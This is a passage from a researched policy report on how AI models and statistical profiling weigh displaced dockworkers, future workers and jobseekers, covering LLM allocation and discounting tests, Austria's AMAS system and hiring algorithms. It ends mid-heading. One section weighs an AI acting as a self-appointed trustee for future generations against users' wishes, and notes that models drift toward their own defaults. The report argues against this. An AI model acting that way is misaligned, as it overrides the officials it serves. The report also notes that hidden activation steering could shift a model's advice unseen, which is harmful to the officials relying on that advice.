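The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of questions and close to 1 if one recipient gets them all. If six of the 12 recipients share the questions equally and the others get none, fairness is 0.5. The researchers also tried some simple rules that don't need a language model.

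| Who allocates the work | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: those with the best record so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

All 20 models shared the work less equally than random choice did. GPT-5's allocation was about as unequal as giving everything to five of the 12 recipients. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian and put the group's output ahead of equality.

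The table only partly supports that. An allocator that aimed only to maximise output should have copied the second rule, yet no model reached an efficiency above 70. GPT-5's allocations were much less equal than the first rule's and only 14 percent more efficient. Some of the inequality therefore did not raise efficiency, perhaps because the models could see only their three most recent turns. The scores reflect both a model's priorities and how well it plays, so we can't infer from them how much more weight it gives one recipient than another.

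Small changes to the instructions also changed the results. Limiting the length of the models' answers made the allocations more unequal, while adding threats and temptations to the prompt made them fairer and less efficient. If a similar effect occurred in policy work, an official who mentioned that newspapers were following the decision could get a different recommendation from one who didn't.

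The recipients in the test were smaller language models, which have no livelihoods to lose. The test involved no one who was displaced or who arrived later, so it is relevant to the port only as evidence of a general tendency.

Asking models about moral principles doesn't settle how they weigh people either. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models, all now old, to rate their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 7. Most agreed more than ordinary people did that one should help others impartially, even at personal sacrifice, and less that one may harm some people for a greater good. At the port, the first attitude supports counting the newcomers fully, but the second may be a reason not to harm the dockworkers for the newcomers' benefit. The first finding was weaker for larger models. GPT-4 scored 3.64 on impartial help, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.15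 and Claude 3 Opus 3.13, compared with 3.65 for the human sample.

Displaced workers may also ask a model for advice themselves. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, each with two options. All three models tended to favour exploration and growth over kindness and connection to other people. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged. A dockworker might reasonably choose either to retrain in another city or to stay near her parents, but a model with this tendency would nudge many people in her position in the same direction.

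### How patient the models are

Psychologists often measure patience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They then estimate a number *k* that fits the answers:

value now = sum ÷ (1 + *k* × days of delay)

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) put 27 such choices to small language models. People typically have a discount rate, *k*, of about 0.013, which makes $100 due in 100 days worth $43 now. The models' rates were three to eight times lower, which makes the same $100 worth at least $67. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with four billion parameters less patient and one with eight billion more patient.

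These numbers don't apply to the port. With *k* at 0.003, within the models' range, the formula makes the newcomers' $300 million worth only about $9 million today. A model that discounts little over a few months would then appear to discount very heavily over thirty years. The questions are also about money for whoever is choosing, so they don't measure fairness between generations.

A second test checked whether models could account for a deadline. They had to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, for a purpose that sometimes had a deadline of one to five years. When there was a deadline, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the study's main model, still chose the later sum about half the time, depending mostly on which option was listed first. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared, only leading commercial ones, including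 the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The smaller Claude models, though, relied on a shortcut that failed at longer horizons.

The researchers also copied internal activity from one run of Qwen3-4B into another and checked whether the model's choice changed. This and other methods suggested that the model chooses between sooner and later rewards in the later half of its 36 layers. Adding an artificial signal at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger signals made the model's writing worse.

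The evidence so far is suggestive and comes from one small model and one kind of financial question. If the method also works in larger models, somebody who controls the software could change how much weight its advice gives to the future without changing the prompt, and an official who read only the prompt would not notice.

Ordinary instructions can have a similar effect. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices under prompts that encouraged them to think about either the future or the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but they only partly adapted to who the decision was for and where that person lived. The phrase "take the long view", which is common in government documents, could act as an unstated discount rate.

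The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Later models may well be more consistent, but that would not make their weights right. If a model always treated one dockworker's loss as equal to 1.3 newcomers' losses, people in the region would still have to ask who chose that ratio.

### Weights from an accountable body

On the most conventional view, a legislature, a minister or a finance ministry should choose the weights and the system should only apply them. HM Treasury already does this for human analysts when it fixes an η and a discount rate. If the software puts those numbers into a published formula, anyone can check the arithmetic, and voters who dislike the numbers know whom to blame. Turobov and Coyle similarly want a department's accountable officer to approve how its analysts use a model.

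American law provides some support. An agency must give "a full analytical defense" of any model it relies on for a rule, as Tech Policy Press notes. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) argues that an agency cannot meet the law's standards by relying on a system that may have considered improper factors without anyone knowing. Another post on Notice & Comment goes further, arguing that the law requires people to take a substantial part in making rules. Courts have not settled how far these duties apply when a language model drafts a rule.

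The objection is that an accountable body answers to people who can vote now. The newcomers can't vote, and 1,000 dockworkers may be too few to matter in a regional election. Officials can also choose weights that serve their allies. SweetREX worked as its developers intended when it looked for rules that cost businesses money. Official weights can also change quickly. US guidance adopted an η of 1.4 in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, so a port plan could fail one year and pass two years later on the same facts.

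These defects are real, but most of them are defects of democratic government, and hiding the weights would not fix them. The practical gaps in official weights seem more serious. An official η does not settle whether a model should stop its analysis after ten years or which groups it should list, and a city manager in Kingsland may have no official weights at all.

### Results under several weights

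Where nobody has set the weights, the system could show how the recommendation depends on them. For the port, suppose again that the dockworkers live on 60 percent of today's average income and that incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year. The plan's weighted net value is then:

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$200 million | +$158 million | +$92 million |
| 1 | +$25 million | −$1 million | −$44 million |
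| 1.4 | −$44 million | −$66 million | −$102 million |

This is more transparent than a single total, and it leaves the choice with the official. It shows, for example, that when η is 1, a pure time preference of half a percent is just enough to reverse the decision.

But someone still has to choose the rows. The plan passes in four of these nine cases, so it looks slightly more likely to be wrong than right. It would pass in seven of 12 if the model added a row for an η of 0.5, or four of 12 if the added row were for an η of 2. An official who wants the cranes can also point to whichever cell supports them. Reporting the turning points reduces this problem, because the η at which the plan starts to fail doesn't depend on how many rows there are.

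The approach also requires somebody who can decide after seeing the results. When an employment service has one training place left, its software can't give the place to a displaced worker under one set of weights and to a school-leaver under another, so whoever runs the service has to choose a rule beforehand.

### A trustee for people who cannot vote

Perhaps an AI system should act as a trustee for future workers and give their interests full weight even if nobody asks it to. People who will start work in thirty years can't strike, vote or hire a lawyer now, as the dockworkers can, so an adviser that responds only to existing pressure will tend to neglect them.

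But nobody appointed this trustee or can dismiss it. Burke's electors could replace him, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest in Bristol because he expected to lose. Future workers have no such power over software. This is a particular concern because Fulay and colleagues found that models moved towards their own defaults when they were supposed to serve people's long-term interests. A model used to represent the unborn could do the same, and no unborn person could contradict it.

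The problem is worse with language models because thousands of governments may use the same few, whereas a human adviser with odd views about the future affects one region. If each model gave later cohorts 20 percent more weight without users knowing, displaced workers would lose out in all of those places at once, and there would be no region with different weights for comparison.

A narrower role is easier to defend, in which the system makes sure that absent people appear in the analysis but doesn't decide how much they count. If an official asks for a ten-year appraisal of the port, the model could produce it and add that most of the expected gains come after those ten years, to people the appraisal leaves out. It should also mention the dockworkers when a request mentions only growth. The model must still judge which groups are worth mentioning, but the official can see the list and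 dispute it, which she can't do with a weight hidden in a total.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies address the question of authority in the rules they write and train their models to follow. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with opposing values. On questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, it asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell a model not to steer users towards its own agenda and to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly.

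Showing several weights fits both documents best, and neither authorizes a model to act for future generations against the user's wishes. Both also allow the first approach. An official can legitimately instruct a model to use the Treasury's η, and the model can do so without endorsing the number.

US agencies are under orders to buy "ideologically neutral" AI, according to *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026). It is hard to see what weight would be neutral, since even counting every dollar equally means choosing an η of zero.

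The public may not know which model an agency used. In Notice & Comment, the advocacy group Governing for Impact describes asking the US personnel office whether it had used AI to prepare a proposed rule, which product it had chosen and how it had bought that product. Similar questions would be useful at the port, but to learn the weights, the public would also need to see the instructions and the assumptions behind the total.

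Even a model that follows its developer's rules closely may choose weights without flagging them. Rules about contested values bring to mind topics like abortion or immigration, and an official's request for the net benefit of driverless cranes doesn't seem to raise such a topic. The model needs a discount rate to answer. It may use 3 percent, a common choice, and at that rate the unweighted plan passes by $24 million.

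## How unemployment services rank jobseekers by their prospects

If the port automates, many of the dockworkers will register with a public employment service. Some services use software to sort their clients, a practice called statistical profiling. A model compares each person with past clients and estimates how likely she is to find work or to stay unemployed for a long time. The model usually has written categories and cut-offs, unlike a language model, so outsiders can see exactly where it treats two people differently.

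The best-documented case is AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service planned to make compulsory for its advisers in January 2021. It never became compulsory, but its rules are public and economists have tested the idea behind it.

### How AMAS sorted jobseekers

Unemployment in Austria rose sharply after the financial crisis, and long-term unemployment stayed high even when the economy recovered. The country's employment service was short of money and thought its programmes were becoming less effective. It believed that people with good prospects would find work without help, and that help would achieve little for people with poor prospects. It therefore wanted to concentrate on the people in between.

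Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, list the thirteen characteristics that AMAS used:

- **Personal:** gender, age group (under 30, 30 to 49, 50 and over), citizenship, education, health restrictions and caring responsibilities.
- **Work history:** type of occupation, share of the last four years in work, number of spells of unemployment, whether any spell lasted more than six months, and earlier participation in support programmes.
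- **Current situation:** the local labour market and the time already spent unemployed.

AMAS looked up past clients with the same combination of characteristics as the jobseeker and calculated how many had found work. The short-term score was the share with at least three months of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term score was the share with at least six months within two years. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of the service's own slides, lists 81,000 possible combinations, of which about 30,500 occurred in the data and only about 7,700 had more than ten cases. In a group of ten, one person's outcome changes the score by ten percentage points, so AMAS merged small groups by ignoring some of the characteristics.

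The two scores placed each person in one of three groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term score of at least 66%, or a job offer | Little, because most would soon find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and full access to programmes |
| Low | Long-term score below 25% | Mainly cheaper counselling from outside providers |

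One example in the slides is a 42-year-old electrical technician in Salzburg who has been unemployed for nine to twelve months. His short-term score is 25 percent and his long-term score is 36 percent, which puts him in the middle group. With a long-term score of 24 percent, he would have been in the low group, and the service would have had much less reason to pay for a course.

It is not entirely clear how much the low group would have lost. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that its members kept access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. But a few expensive measures can account for a large part of a budget. The service had also agreed performance indicators for 2020 that excluded the low group when counting successful support and the length of cases, so finding a low-group client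 a job carried no weight in an office's results on those indicators.

AMAS did not factor in why people had lost their jobs, so it could not distinguish displaced workers from other jobseekers. A dockworker with thirty years of steady employment might at first score well enough for the high group, which got the least help. AMAS also counted any unsubsidised job that lasted long enough as a success, whatever it paid. In the Washington State study, lower hourly pay made up most of the long-run earnings loss, which this measure of success would not have captured.

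### Where age entered

Age affected the scores, and a separate rule in AMAS moved anyone aged 18 to 24 from the low group to the middle one. A 40-year-old with the same score stayed in the low group unless an adviser overruled the model. According to Marte-Huainigg, advisers could not change a classification that came from one of the service's own rules, so they could not move the younger person back to the low group.

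Older people had some protection too. The service treated disabled people and people aged 50 and over as target groups and would fund their programmes whatever their score. A 55-year-old dockworker in the low group could therefore still get a wage subsidy, though she would lose the intensive counselling. People aged 25 to 49 had neither protection unless they belonged to another target group.

The official reason for the youth rule was Austria's promise, in place since 2017, of a training place for people under 25 who have only compulsory schooling and cannot find an apprenticeship. Keeping a promise is a good reason to treat someone differently, but the rule also applied to young people the promise did not cover, such as a 23-year-old who had finished an apprenticeship and lost her job.

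Young jobseekers have more working years left, which could justify giving them some priority even with equal weights. But that priority would decline gradually with age rather than drop suddenly at 25, since a 26-year-old has nearly as many working years left as a 24-year-old. The argument also assumes that the benefit of a course lasts for decades.

Another possible reason is that young people have short work histories, so the model has less data about them. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the AMAS model on young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it would misclassify more than 30 percent of them. The service put the model's overall accuracy at about 80 percent. If low scores are often wrong, it makes sense not to withhold support because of them. But AMAS also had incomplete histories for recent immigrants, and no similar rule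 protected immigrants who were 25 or older.

The later date of a gain cannot justify the rule, because the 22-year-old and the 40-year-old both need help now. Poverty or a claim to compensation might favour either of them, but AMAS did not measure poverty or such claims. A 40-year-old with a mortgage who trained for a job that no longer exists may well have the stronger claim.

### Predicted outcome and predicted impact

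AMAS estimated how well each jobseeker would do. To decide who should get a training place, the service also needs to estimate how much the training would improve that person's prospects. Someone with excellent prospects may gain nothing from a course, and someone with poor prospects may gain a lot or nothing.

Suppose a programme has 100 places. It raises the share of people in work from 20 to 30 percent in the low group, and from 50 to 56 percent in the middle group. Giving all the places to the low group would put ten more people in work, compared with six if they went to the middle group. But an agency that only counts how many participants find work would choose the middle group, because 56 of its participants would end up with jobs, compared with 30 from the low group.

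If places cost the same, the agency can justify preferring the middle group only if it values a job there at least 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as much as a job in the low group. That weight might be justified, for instance if middle-group jobs lasted much longer. If a place in the low group cost twice as much as one in the middle group, the same money would produce more jobs in the middle group, so the agency could prefer that group even while valuing all jobs equally.

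The Austrian service assumed that the impact was largest in the middle group. That is plausible, but a model that predicts only who will find work cannot confirm it.

### What the Austrian evaluation found

Eppel and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), tested the assumption on people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. Advisers then assigned programmes without AMAS, so its scores could not have influenced who got help. The researchers reconstructed the scores with a similar statistical model, using cut-offs of 55 and 30 percent instead of AMAS's 66 and 25. About 28 percent of people fell into the low group, 59 percent into the middle and 13 percent into the high.

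They then matched each participant with up to four similar people who had not entered a programme that month. The factors they matched on included age, education, health, time unemployed and fifteen years of work history. The table shows the percentage-point difference between participants and their matches in the share who had unsubsidised jobs three years later.

| Programme | Middle group | Low group |
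|---|---|---|
| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit enterprises | +4.4 | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, if none of the jobs would have existed otherwise | +18.3 | +23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, if all of the jobs would have existed anyway | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | +5.7 | +6.5 |
| Training that the service commissions | +4.5 | +2.3 |

On these figures, moving 1,000 temporary jobs from the low group to the middle one would leave 12 fewer people in work after three years. But the standard errors that Eppel and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on this 1.2-point gap, so the programme may work equally well in both groups.

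The result for wage subsidies depends on the share of subsidized jobs that would have existed anyway. An earlier Austrian study put that share at about half. Halfway between the two estimates, the effect is about 10 points in the middle group and 12 in the low group. The low group benefits more unless the share exceeds about 85 percent in both groups. Eppel and colleagues also expect the share to be lower in the low group, because employers are less likely to hire these people without a subsidy.

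Commissioned training is the exception. Moving 1,000 places to the middle group would put 22 more people in work. A service that wants as many people as possible in work should compare effects in percentage points. Eppel and colleagues point out that the relative effect is slightly larger in the low group, at 10.8 percent against 9.9 percent, but that is because few people in that group find work without training. Training was also the most widely used of the four programmes, but almost three-quarters of its participants already came from the middle group, so the service had fewer places left to move.

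Eppel and colleagues conclude that the planned shift would probably not have brought the gains the service expected, and that support should stay focused on the most disadvantaged. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the results for commissioned training, where favouring the low group means counting a job there as worth about twice as much. Based on these figures, it seems better to rank people separately for each programme, because the group that gains most from a wage subsidy may not gain most from a course.

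Matching can't rule out every difference between participants and others, such as motivation. Advisers may also have picked the low-group clients who were most likely to benefit, in which case offering programmes to the rest would achieve less. The effects are measured per participant, not per euro spent, and they varied a lot within each group. They also aren't specific to displaced workers, since nearly two-thirds of the low group had been unemployed for a long time.

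The programmes raised employment mainly by keeping people in the labour force rather than by reducing the number who were unemployed. This is especially relevant to older dockworkers because, in the American surveys, older displaced workers were much more likely than younger ones to have left the labour force. A service that withdraws support from someone because she seems unlikely to find work may make her more likely to stop looking.

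### The ban and the court rulings

Austria's Data Protection Authority stopped AMAS before anyone had published this evidence. In August 2020 it banned the system from 1 January 2021, the planned launch date, unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It argued that no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling. It also thought AMAS might break Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, and the authority did not consider those guidelines binding on the service.

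The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the authority appealed. Three years later, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies on it heavily. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) applied the same reasoning two weeks later in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that even if advisers made the final decision, the score was still an automated decision if it largely determined a person's group. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how much advisers would rely on the score.

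By then the only remaining dispute was whether AMAS made decisions in the sense of Article 22. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that the Supreme Administrative Court accepted the service's general right to process the data.

On 1 September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the public employment service's algorithm complied with the GDPR (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers interviewed each client before deciding, were trained in what the model left out, and could change its classification. The software could not reverse their changes, and the service monitored whether advisers were accepting the scores without question.

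The ruling came too late to matter in practice. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had to delete its AMAS data and development work in autumn 2020, losing almost everything it had built for about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, said that it would not revive AMAS and that today one would probably use AI instead.

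The court found AMAS lawful because advisers could depart freely from its scores. But the more often they did so, the less support would move to the middle group, as the original plan intended. Advisers may also ignore such scores altogether. In a large Swiss field experiment that Eppel and colleagues cite, giving caseworkers access to a statistical support system did not significantly change what they did.

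### Kentucky and Flanders

American states have used similar predictions for the opposite purpose. Since the 1990s, they have profiled people who claim unemployment benefits and sent those with the worst prospects to compulsory employment and training services. Black, Smith and colleagues studied Kentucky's programme in 2003. According to Eppel and colleagues' summary of the results, the requirement shortened benefit claims and raised average earnings, but its effect on people had little systematic relationship to how long their claims were predicted to last.

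So Kentucky's score was a poor guide to who would benefit. But if everyone gains about the same amount, serving the people with the worst prospects first doesn't reduce total earnings, and an official who cares even slightly more about the worse off has a good reason to do it. The Austrian plan would need a different justification, because it gave less to people with poor prospects.

A service can also rank people by predicted impact, using past participants' results to estimate which programme would help each person most. A 2007 study by Lechner and Smith compared this method with the choices of Swiss caseworkers. The caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rates as assigning people at random, while the statistical method did significantly better. Someone still has to decide whether a year of work for a 55-year-old counts the same as one for a 20-year-old, and what to offer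 people whom no programme seems to help.

The employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, has used its scores more modestly. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), the scores help caseworkers and managers prioritize whom to contact, starting with the people at highest risk of staying unemployed. Achterhold and colleagues (2025) also describe the tool as in use. They cite research showing that it wrongly flagged older people, disabled people and people of non-Belgian origin as high-risk more often than others.

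The harm from such a mistake depends on how the service uses the score. In Flanders, an older jobseeker who would have found work anyway gets an early phone call, and someone who needed it more may have to wait. Under the Austrian plan, a 45-year-old whose score was just as wrong could have lost her chance of a training course.

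## How hiring systems treat employment gaps, age and unfamiliar applicants

An employment service exists to help the dockworkers, even if it ranks them badly, but an employer only wants to fill its vacancies and may use software to decide which applications a recruiter reads. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, cite a 2021 survey in which 94 percent of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates.

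### How a layoff can lower a score

Many of these tools learn from a firm's past decisions. Li and colleagues describe two common methods. One predicts whether a recruiter would have interviewed the applicant. The other predicts whether the firm would have hired the applicant, but treats everyone the firm didn't interview as someone it wouldn't have hired. Both methods mix up the recruiters' choices with the applicants' ability.

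Suppose a warehouse company received 210 applications from people who had been out of work for over a year, interviewed ten of them and hired three. It also received 400 applications from people without such a gap, interviewed 100 and hired 30. It hired 30 percent of the people it interviewed in both groups. But if its screening software counts every applicant who wasn't hired as a failure, including those who were never interviewed, the success rates are 1.4 percent for people with a gap and 7.5 percent for the others. A displaced worker with a gap would then get a much lower score, although the interview results don't justify it.

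Deleting employment gaps from the data wouldn't necessarily help, because software can calculate them from job dates. Those dates also don't show why a job ended. When a port dismisses everybody, losing the job reveals almost nothing about any one worker, but on a résumé it can look the same as being fired for poor work.

A long career can have a similar effect. If most of the company's successful recruits had about five years' experience, someone with thirty years on the docks won't resemble them. She may also have held job titles that no recent recruit has.

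### Evidence on gaps and job titles

Human recruiters seem less likely to interview people who have been unemployed for a long time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2013 and 2019 as evidence of this. Software that learns from those recruiters could do the same.

The evidence on how language models treat employment gaps is limited and old. NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023) describes a test of GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude. Researchers added a mention of parental leave to some résumés and asked the models whether each one fitted a job category, such as teaching or construction. The mention led to wrong answers most often from Claude and less often from GPT-3.5, while Bard was consistent. Companies replaced all three models long ago, and the test had them sort résumés into categories rather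 than choose whom to interview. Employers may also view parental leave differently from a layoff.

A newer test, *BiasLab* (2026), asked ten models whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others. All ten leaned overall towards saying they do, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B leaned slightly against that view when the question put it in positive terms. A model that says these candidates perform equally well could still rank a résumé with a gap lower. *BiasLab* adds that no known study has established whether people with gaps perform as well once hired, so it is unclear how much of any penalty would be a mistake.

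There seems to be no published test of how current models rank two otherwise identical applicants when one has been out of work for a year after a layoff. Recent tests of résumé screening have mostly looked at other things. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) covers 16,800 evaluations in which four models assessed résumés with different qualifications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses paired applications to test fourteen models for racial bias.

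The 2023 results are a poor guide to current models, because models can change a lot in a few years. The only 2023 model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* favoured white applicants by about 2 percentage points. Every later model in the paper either showed no significant difference or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. Any penalty for time out of work may have changed just as much.

Evidence on job titles is indirect too. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compares how models judge different versions of a résumé that show the same competence. Even the models that were best at recognising strong candidates reversed a large share of their decisions between versions. So it could matter whether a dockworker calls herself a "winchman" or a "lifting equipment operator". The test covered only open-weight models, which anyone can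 download, and commercial screening products may be more consistent.

### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

A firm that interviews only people who resemble its past recruits never finds out how well others would do. Li and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try others in case they pay more (exploration).

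Ordinary supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known results, only exploits. It ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. Li and colleagues built a model that adds a bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + α × unfamiliarity

The number α sets how much the firm values exploration. Li and colleagues use 1.96, which makes the score an optimistic but statistically plausible estimate of the applicant's chances. If the model considers only one trait, the second part is:

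unfamiliarity = distance from the average ÷ √(sum of squared distances among past interviewees)

Suppose that trait is years of experience, and the firm has interviewed 2,500 people with an average of five years and a standard deviation of three. The bottom of the fraction is √(2,500 × 3²), or 150. A dockworker with 30 years' experience is 25 years from the average, so her bonus is 1.96 × 25 ÷ 150, or 0.33. If her predicted chance is 5 percent, her score is 0.38. Another applicant with six years' experience has a 20 percent chance but a bonus of only 0.01, so he scores 0.21. The exploring model therefore ranks her above him, which reverses the ordinary model's ranking. Once the firm has interviewed 100 people with 30 years' experience, the bonus for that much experience falls by half.

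Li and colleagues tested the idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting and data science, and all required a degree. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants after reading their applications, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire. The researchers trained both models on the first two years of applications, then had them choose from later applicants and updated them as results came in.

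| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants. They made up a larger share of the exploring model's selections than of the recruiters', although nobody had told the model to increase diversity. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, their share of its selections fell to 14 percent, still above their share of the recruiters' selections.

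The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues mainly used the results of similar applicants whom the firm did interview. This would overstate the models' hiring rates if recruiters had screened out applicants with weaknesses that the data don't show. But the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which makes such an overestimate less likely.

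The study measures an applicant's quality by whether the firm hired them, which depends on the firm's own judgement. Job performance data covered at most 233 people. The models did not use age or employment gaps, so the study supports the method in general but does not show how it would affect displaced workers.

### When displaced workers would benefit

On these estimates, the exploring model would produce about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary one, and some current applicants with better predicted chances would lose their interviews. But the firm would learn about people it used to overlook, which could help later applicants like them.

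α resembles a weight on the future because, when it is zero, the model does not count what the firm could learn from today's interviews. But Li and colleagues took its value, 1.96, from statistics rather than from a view about how much later applicants matter.

The later benefit is less certain than the early disadvantage. The ordinary model's advantage seemed to disappear by the end of the 16-month test, but the estimates were noisy and neither model showed clear signs of learning. The researchers therefore ran simulations in which one group of applicants steadily became stronger. The exploring model detected the improvement sooner, especially if the ordinary model had rarely chosen applicants from that group. In simulations where applicants became weaker, it selected far fewer minority applicants once it had detected the decline.

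Displaced workers would benefit if the firm had interviewed few people like them and had underestimated how well they would do. The bonus goes to any rare kind of applicant, so a theatre graduate applying for a job in finance might get it too. A firm that has already interviewed hundreds of people with employment gaps would give the next one only a small bonus. If a thousand dockworkers applied in the same month, the first interviews would remove much of the bonus for the rest.

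The interviewers also have to be fair. If they hold a gap against people, their rejections will strengthen the model's prediction that people with gaps don't get hired. Even if the interviews go well, much of the benefit may come too late for today's dockworkers and go to people who lose their jobs in a later closure.

### Rejection from every job

After one employer rejects an applicant, another may judge her differently, but that is less likely if both use the same software. Bommasani and colleagues studied the vendor pymetrics, which screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

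Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing information. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from people chosen at random from the pymetrics database. The models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, and an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

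Ten percent of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them. If each application had independently had a 41.8 percent chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected every time, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates varied by position, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for that and still found significantly more people rejected from every position than chance would explain.

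The result for ten applications is based on only 522 people, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people, roughly 3,600 of whom got no recommendation.

The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her at many employers. Some employers also used the same model, so she received the same score at each of them. By contrast, when the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The two sets of data differ in other ways, including the kinds of jobs, so the comparison doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the difference.

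Applying more widely would have reduced the risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants against 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers limited the choice to jobs linked by shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

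A displaced dockworker may not have 25 suitable jobs within reach. Nearly 13 percent of the applications in the study were for labouring and material-moving jobs, the kind she might look for. If the warehouses near the port use the same vendor's hiring software, a rejection by one makes rejection by the others more likely. Each month without work also lengthens the gap on her résumé, which may count against her with employers that use other software.

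The study doesn't show that any of these rejections were mistakes, because it had no independent measure of the applicants' ability. It also reports no results by age or employment gap. Results by age would be useful because processing speed tends to decline with age.

### What American law allows

Employers in the United States generally may not program their hiring software to give older applicants less weight. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 forbids employers to reject people aged 40 or over because of their age, except in narrow cases where age is a genuine requirement of the job. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the act lets employers favour older workers over younger ones. Some state laws, however, protect younger workers too.

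This rules out one argument for preferring younger people in hiring. A region with one training place may have reason to give it to the person with more working years left, but an employer that turned down a 58-year-old for having fewer years left would be rejecting him for his age.

The law is less clear about software that doesn't use age but lowers applicants' scores for gaps or long careers. Federal law doesn't protect people for being unemployed, so a penalty for gaps is a problem mainly if it stands in for age, disability or another protected trait. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two tend to rise together. An employer may still be liable for a neutral rule that mainly harms its older employees, unless the rule rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts have disagreed about whether job applicants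 can bring such claims.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

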